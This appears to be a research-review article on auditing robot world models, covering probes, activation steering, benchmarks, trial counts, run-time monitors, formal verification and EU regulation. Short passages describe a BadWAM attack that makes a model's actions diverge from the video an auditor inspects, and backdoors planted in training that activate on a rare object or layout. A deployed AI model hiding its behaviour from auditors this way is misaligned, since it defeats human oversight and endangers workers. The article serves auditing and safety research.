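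In DIAMOND, a correction persists mainly through the newest generated frame, and in DreamerV3 through the recurrent memory. STORM, which combines a sampled state with a transformer's history, relies on both. An edit to DIAMOND therefore has to appear in the picture to last, so it's unclear how the model could retain a change to an object that is out of sight.

A model can succeed at a task without having a usable internal simulator. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) calls a world model faithful if its learned dynamics match the environment's. In effect, encoding a state and then advancing it inside the model should give the same result as advancing the real environment and then encoding the new state. None of the leading models it examined solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

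### Changing the prompt or the picture instead

Nobody has applied the full editability test to a large video generator. Researchers mostly change the input to those models and judge the resulting videos.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests nine video generators on 319 pairs of descriptions. The descriptions in each pair differ in a single physical detail, such as gentle or hard braking, and the generator receives each one with the same real frame from a car or robot camera. A vision-language model then judges whether the two videos differ as physics predicts. Grok Imagine scored highest, at 51.7%, and Veo 3.1 scored 50.9%. On average, the generators produced the right difference in outcome in 40% of pairs that varied force or speed, 14% of those that varied surface friction, and 7% of those that varied an object's mass, which the input frame doesn't reveal.

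Cai and colleagues emphasise that two videos can each look right and still fail as a pair, but their figures suggest this is uncommon. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 cases, and the outcomes differed correctly in about 92% of those. Most pairs that fail therefore include at least one video that is faulty by itself.

In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) change the picture instead of the prompt. They render falls, collisions and objects passing behind others, and vary the camera position, the setting, the object or its colour. The best open model produced a successful video 36% of the time. Changing the viewpoint strongly affected quality in every model, although it does not change the physics. The consistency score compares the quality of the videos, not their content, so a model could score as consistent by making the same mistake in every version.

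Both benchmarks measure whether predictions respond properly to a changed situation, which a planner needs them to do. But a new prompt or picture makes the network compute everything afresh, so a correct video doesn't show whether the network stores the relevant quantity anywhere an engineer could inspect or change it. A wrong video doesn't show that the quantity is missing, either.

Testing a model with changed inputs is still a sensible first step before editing its activations. Liu and Chen checked that their network predicted the right future when it received the changed velocity as ordinary input before trying to write the change into its hidden state. If a video generator draws the wrong collision even when its input shows a faster ball, researchers can't tell whether a failed internal edit is due to the edit or to the model's physics.

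## What an audit before deployment could and could not establish

A hypothetical warehouse robot picks items from a shelf. Sometimes a box hides an item for three seconds, and the robot must still reach for it in the right place. Before buying the robot, the warehouse operator asks an auditor whether the robot's video model will retain the item's location while it is hidden. To answer from the model's activations, the auditor would have to establish four things, each with a different test.

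| Claim | Test available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the hidden item and its position | A probe, tested on new scenes and on matched scenes without the item | Results on real footage, and on items hidden for longer than the model's input window |
| The predictor keeps the item for as long as the task needs | Comparing its output with the encoded scene, with and without the item, at each delay | Results under planning conditions, with the robot's own actions as input |
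| The planner or policy uses the item | Changing the item in the activations and checking whether the robot's movements change to match | A result of this kind for a hidden object |
| All this holds where the robot will work | Trials on site, with items and lighting drawn from real work | Enough independent trials, with predictions logged alongside outcomes |

Internal evidence can rule out a model with much less work than it takes to approve one, because one faulty step is enough to reject it. For example, V-JEPA 2's encoder identifies a ball in a closed box almost perfectly, but its predictor's output soon loses that information. An auditor could therefore reject a planner that compares those predictions with encoded images, without running a robot.

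Approval is harder because a good probe score supports only the first claim, and only if it passes the five checks that Ghorbani recommends. It can't establish the third claim, because networks often don't respond when researchers edit a state that probes can read accurately.

The auditor also has to work out how long the item is missing from the model's input. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller built from an NVIDIA video model. On one robot, the controller pauses for 0.95 seconds to plan and then moves for 2 seconds. If it observes the scene once per plan, its observations are 2.95 seconds apart, and an item hidden for three seconds is missing from at least one of them. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Keeping track of an item between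 observations would then require a much longer memory than the 3.5 seconds Xie and Alanwar examined.

### What researchers have found inside models that act

The third claim needs evidence from models that control something, such as a robot. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. World-action models also predict the video that should follow. Researchers have begun to change activations in both kinds of model and count how often the robot then succeeds, which tests the claim much better than another probe would.

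Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, studied three world-action models in simulation. They recorded activations in normal conditions and with a tilted camera, a different gripper starting position, or noisy images. After reducing the activations to three dimensions, they measured how well a flat boundary separated normal runs from disturbed ones. Then they pushed the activations back towards normal while the robot worked, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that depended on how far the activations were from normal. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

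| | No push | Fixed push | Adjusted push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera tilted | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noisy images | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera tilted | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
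| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The gains on noisy images in the first two models are too large to be chance, but those for the camera and gripper in Cosmos-Policy are only a little over two standard errors. Most usefully for an auditor, the activations indicated before steering whether it would help. Normal and disturbed runs separated clearly in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but hardly at all in LingBot-VA, where steering brought no clear benefit. The comparison lacks a control that pushes the activations equally far in a random direction, and Hong and colleagues found that the analysis has to be repeated for each new setting.

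In *RoboIRS* (2026), Lei, Liu and colleagues instead recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts at each task by π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and trained linear classifiers to distinguish the activations in successes from those in failures. They then used the classifiers' weights as steering directions, which raised π0.5's average success on 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds from 44.4% to 66.2%. The same method raised Cosmos Policy's success from 35.4% to 55.4%.

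These directions affect what the robot does, but it is unclear what they represent. Lei and colleagues determined by trial whether to push along a direction or against it, and a push towards "failure" sometimes helped. They also warn that a direction that separates successes from failures may not cause either. In a failed attempt, the label switches to "failure" once the gripper leaves the region that successful attempts passed through, so a classifier could do well using only the arm's position.

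Work on other vision-language-action models has the same gap. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions linked to speed and direction of movement, and changed a robot's behaviour by activating them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that two earlier steering studies each covered at most two models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five such models in which averaging activations over tokens destroyed information needed for action, even though reconstruction from the averages remained good. Many of the probes on video encoders also average over tokens, so an auditor who copied them could miss information a policy relies on.

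None of these experiments changes whether an object exists, where a hidden object is, or which of two events came first. There seems to be no published study of V-JEPA 2-AC's internals. The nearest evidence concerns the kind of encoder it uses. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) trained probes to read actions from the frozen features of ten models. The probes worked better on features from models trained on video over time than on features from models trained to reconstruct. *From Generation to Simulation* says probing of this kind shows that the prediction objective causes the result, but according to the probing study itself, its comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective because the models differ in other ways.

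Software agents use world models too. WebWorld, for example, learned from records of web browsing to simulate long sequences of web pages. The four claims also apply to a web model, with an item in a shopping basket replacing an object behind a box, but probes and interventions on physical scenes can't support the claims for that model.

In the missing warehouse experiment, an auditor would run the policy on two matched scenes, with the item hidden behind the left box in one and the right box in the other. The auditor would then copy the activations for the hidden item from the first run into the second and see whether the arm reaches left. Copying activations from a scene with an empty shelf, and from one with a different item in the same place, would show whether the item's position is what matters.

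### Whether a robot acts on what it imagines

A world-action model generates a video of what it predicts will happen, which gives an audit some information about whether the policy will succeed. *GreenWAM* (2026) tested a world-action model in simulated scenes with random textures, lighting, clutter and table height. The success rate fell from 85% where the predicted video was most accurate to 27% where it was least accurate. This is only a correlation, since a confusing scene could make both the video and the movement worse. The policy can also fail when the video is accurate, as in one ordinary scene where the video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order.

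Predicting video might also help a policy only during training. In *Cosmos Policy*, average success on a household benchmark was 67.1% for the full system and 62.5% without some of the extra training signals. It fell most when the policy no longer learned to predict the future state. This shows that the training helps, but not that the finished policy uses its predictions to choose actions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains a policy on video prediction but doesn't generate future video when the policy acts, so an audit would have no predicted video to inspect.

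Even where a model produces a video of the future it predicts, that video can be misleading. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack called BadWAM, which makes a world-action model's movements drift away from its predicted future, so an auditor who watched only the video would see nothing wrong.

Removing the past from a policy's input is a cruder test, but it measures whether the policy uses the past. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy with different amounts of history on six simulated tasks that need memory. In one task, identical cups cover three coloured blocks, and the robot has to lift the cups in a given order of block colour. Out of 300 attempts across the six tasks, the policy succeeded in 23 with no history, 55 with a short window, 50 with the full history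 and 64 with a compressed memory.

The policy evidently uses some of what it saw earlier. But it still failed five times out of six with every sampled frame available, so having the information in the input is far from enough. Some of those failures may be dropped blocks rather than lapses of memory. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real robots, where the performance of a policy without memory collapsed on tasks whose progress it couldn't see, while a policy with memory averaged 78.0%. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) offers a benchmark, LIBERO-Mem, that includes tasks with hidden objects. All of these tests measure only the robot's outward behavior, so a failure doesn't show which part of the process failed.

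### How many trials are enough

Suppose the auditor hides an item from the warehouse robot 60 times, and the robot finds it every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A robot that makes a thousand such picks a day could fail 49 times daily and still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect audit. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or one failure a day, the auditor needs

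n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

trials without a failure. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours of robot time. If the robot fails once along the way, the number rises to about 4,700.

Sixty test cases is a realistic number for an audit. Xie and Alanwar's main test of V-JEPA 2 has 60 scenes, and Hong's team ran 30 trials per task on Cosmos-Policy. Samples of this size are large enough to compare models but far too small to show that failures are rare.

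Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 items, each hidden 100 times, the robot's memory might depend entirely on the item. It might always remember a red mug, for example, and never remember a clear bottle. Repeating an item would then add no information, and the auditor would effectively have 30 trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 9.5%. Real cases fall between this one and full independence, so new items, shelves and times of day add more information than repeats.

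Internal evidence could help the auditor choose which cases to test, but it can't replace these trials. If a probe reads hidden items less clearly when they are small or the box is shiny, the auditor can test more small items and shiny boxes, which raises the chance of finding a failure. The resulting sample contains more hard cases than ordinary work does, so the simple formula no longer applies, and the auditor would have to weight the results to correct for the difference.

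### Why a pass on rendered scenes may not carry over

A computer can render 3,000 scenes overnight, but the calculation then gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for scenes from that renderer, not for the warehouse. Xie and Alanwar's results suggest that this difference matters. Their coin-tracking model did much worse on hands from magic films than in its controlled test, and familiarity with the graphics may have helped their models on rendered scenes.

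Simulated physics is another source of error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that simulators use simplified physics, which lets a model succeed through shortcuts that fail in reality. It also explains that real trials are hard to standardise because hardware wears out and no two trials start in exactly the same state.

*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to predict observations could recommend impossible actions or approve unsafe ones when the underlying physics changed but the visible scene stayed the same. Better graphics can't solve this problem, because an empty box can look identical to one full of bricks. A robot may therefore drop a box even if it remembers perfectly where the box is.

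Planning makes errors more likely to matter than a random test would suggest. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly rates one plan in a hundred as excellent, and the planner considers a hundred independent plans, the chance that at least one of them is such a mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A planner will tend to choose a plan that looks best because of the model's errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this as planners exploiting a model's errors, and adds that small errors also accumulate when a model uses its own predictions as input. An auditor should therefore test the model on the actions its planner selects, because a low average error on recorded actions could hide the problem completely.

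### Faults measured from outside

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, tried to measure how often world models fail. They ran existing models and sorted the faults into categories, such as objects that appear or vanish abruptly, violations of physics, and failure to follow the instruction.

Automatic judges scored six video generators from 1 to 4 in each category, and the averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Temporal consistency, which covers objects that appear, vanish or change from frame to frame, scored lowest or tied for lowest for all six, at 1.8 to 2.2. In one generated street scene, a blue car suddenly appears from behind a truck. Scenes with too little movement also lose points in this category, so it measures more than object permanence. Baraldi and colleagues consider human raters more reliable than automatic judges.

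The robot results depended heavily on the wording of the task. Octo, a robot policy, moved the right object in 47.9% of 288 example sub-tasks and got it onto its target in 16.0%. On 75 sub-tasks with new instructions, such as placing an object to the right of a plate instead of on it, those rates fell to 16% and zero. RoboGen, which uses a language model to set up tasks and rewards in a simulator, broke physical conformity in five of its 11 tasks (45.5%), for instance by hitting the table, compared with about 5% for Octo and a similar policy, RT-1-X. With only 11 tasks, RoboGen's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%.

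The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current robots. The review also uses "world model" broadly enough to include Octo and RT-1-X, which output movements and never predict a scene. Its categories are still a reasonable checklist for on-site trials.

### Watching for surprise while the robot runs

An audit before deployment covers only what the auditor thought to test, while a run-time monitor keeps checking as the robot operates. The simplest monitor compares each prediction with what the camera shows next and stops the robot when the error passes a threshold. This is the violation-of-expectation test without the matched pair of possible and impossible videos, and the V-JEPA models did much worse when they had no such pair to compare.

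Even a far better monitor would raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If one pick in a thousand fails, a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal picks would produce nine true alarms and about 500 false ones over 10,000 picks. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

A monitor built on the robot's own video model has a worse weakness. If the model has lost track of the item behind the box, it predicts a bare shelf. When the item has fallen off, the bare shelf matches the prediction and the monitor raises no alarm. When the item is still there, the monitor raises an alarm as the item comes back into view. The monitor is wrong in both cases, for the same reason as the planner.

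Liu and colleagues call the general problem a predictive safety illusion, in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe. They argue that the monitor must be independent of the model it checks, and they propose measuring how often the monitor approves an action that turns out to be unsafe. This requires logs that record each predicted risk alongside the monitor's decision and the actual outcome, and they found no public benchmark that supplies them.

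Classifiers on a policy's activations are a possible alternative. In *RoboIRS*, such classifiers distinguished successful from failed held-out attempts with an average AUC of 0.88 on the tasks they were trained for. That might be accurate enough to justify slowing a robot down or requesting a second camera angle, but not to certify anything. The classifiers would also need retraining for each new task, which requires first collecting examples of failure.

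Of these methods, only behavioural trials test the whole chain at once. Their main weakness is that they can miss faults with rare triggers. As Liu and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant a backdoor during training so that the model performs normally until a particular object or layout appears. Three thousand random trials would almost certainly not include that trigger. This is a good reason to look inside the model as well, but nobody has yet built a shared collection of deliberately compromised models for testing whether internal audits catch such faults.

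### Auditing, verifying, or both

Liu and colleagues list auditing implicit world models as an open challenge. They use the term for policies that have learned physical expectations without producing a prediction that anyone can inspect. When a robot running such a policy reaches for the wrong place, an outsider can't easily tell whether the policy's expectations were wrong or the robot moved badly despite correct ones. Activation patching could in principle distinguish these cases, since it doesn't need an explicit prediction.

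Engineers could design a model so that some of its internal numbers, such as an object's speed, stay readable, and have software check them against limits while the robot runs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this insufficient by itself and recommends combining learned models with control theory or formal verification, so that their stability can be proved. Its claim that these checks are not enough fits the evidence that a network can ignore information a probe reads. The paper also expresses doubt that explanations alone protect people, because operators tend to over-rely on a realistic prediction even when it is wrong.

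*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sketches what verification might look like for a warehouse delivery robot. An engineer specifies in formal logic that the robot must eventually deliver the package and always avoid collisions. While the robot learns, it also builds a simplified model of its surroundings that a program can search exhaustively. The program checks the robot's policy against the requirement and reports how far the simplified model can be trusted. In one example, the robot discovers a shortcut it rarely visited in training. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, so the verifier has to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

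The guarantee is only as good as the simplified model. Suppose the program proves that the probability of a collision in the model is at most p, and that the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε at every step. Over T steps, the probability in the real warehouse is then at most

p + Tε.

An ε of 0.001 per step adds up to ten percentage points over a hundred steps. Measuring ε in the real world takes trials, so sample size is a problem again. More fundamentally, the program can account for a forklift behind a shelf only if the forklift is in the model, so verification needs object permanence as much as planning does. Delgrange presents this approach as a research agenda and acknowledges that current methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

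Thorpe and colleagues propose making the task smaller by building, for each question, the simplest physical model that preserves the distinctions the answer depends on. For the hidden item, that might be a short list of objects with positions, much like the explicit trackers that already do well on hidden blocks. An auditor could read this list directly, but would still have to test whether the vision system fills it in correctly, which is a familiar kind of test.

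### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows evidence from inside a model but doesn't specifically require probes or interventions. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their makers to document how they tested them. An outside body assessing a system can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, so in practice it relies first on behavioural tests and documentation.

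The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, covers machines more directly. It requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. For software-based safety systems in such machines, it also requires data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. Liu and colleagues regard existing safety and cybersecurity standards as a useful baseline, but want robots with world models to log more, including the model's assumptions about the scene, its predictions and the actions its monitor blocked. With such logs, an investigator could check after an accident whether the model had lost track of an object or the planner had failed to account for it.

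Access may be the first obstacle. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that many commercial perception and control systems are closed and resist independent auditing, and an auditor without the activations can test only the last of the four claims. The stakes also depend on what the box hides. If the model forgets a mug, the warehouse loses a few seconds, and safety law has little bearing on it. If the box hides a worker's hand, forgetting it is a safety failure, and a limit of one in a thousand would be far too high.
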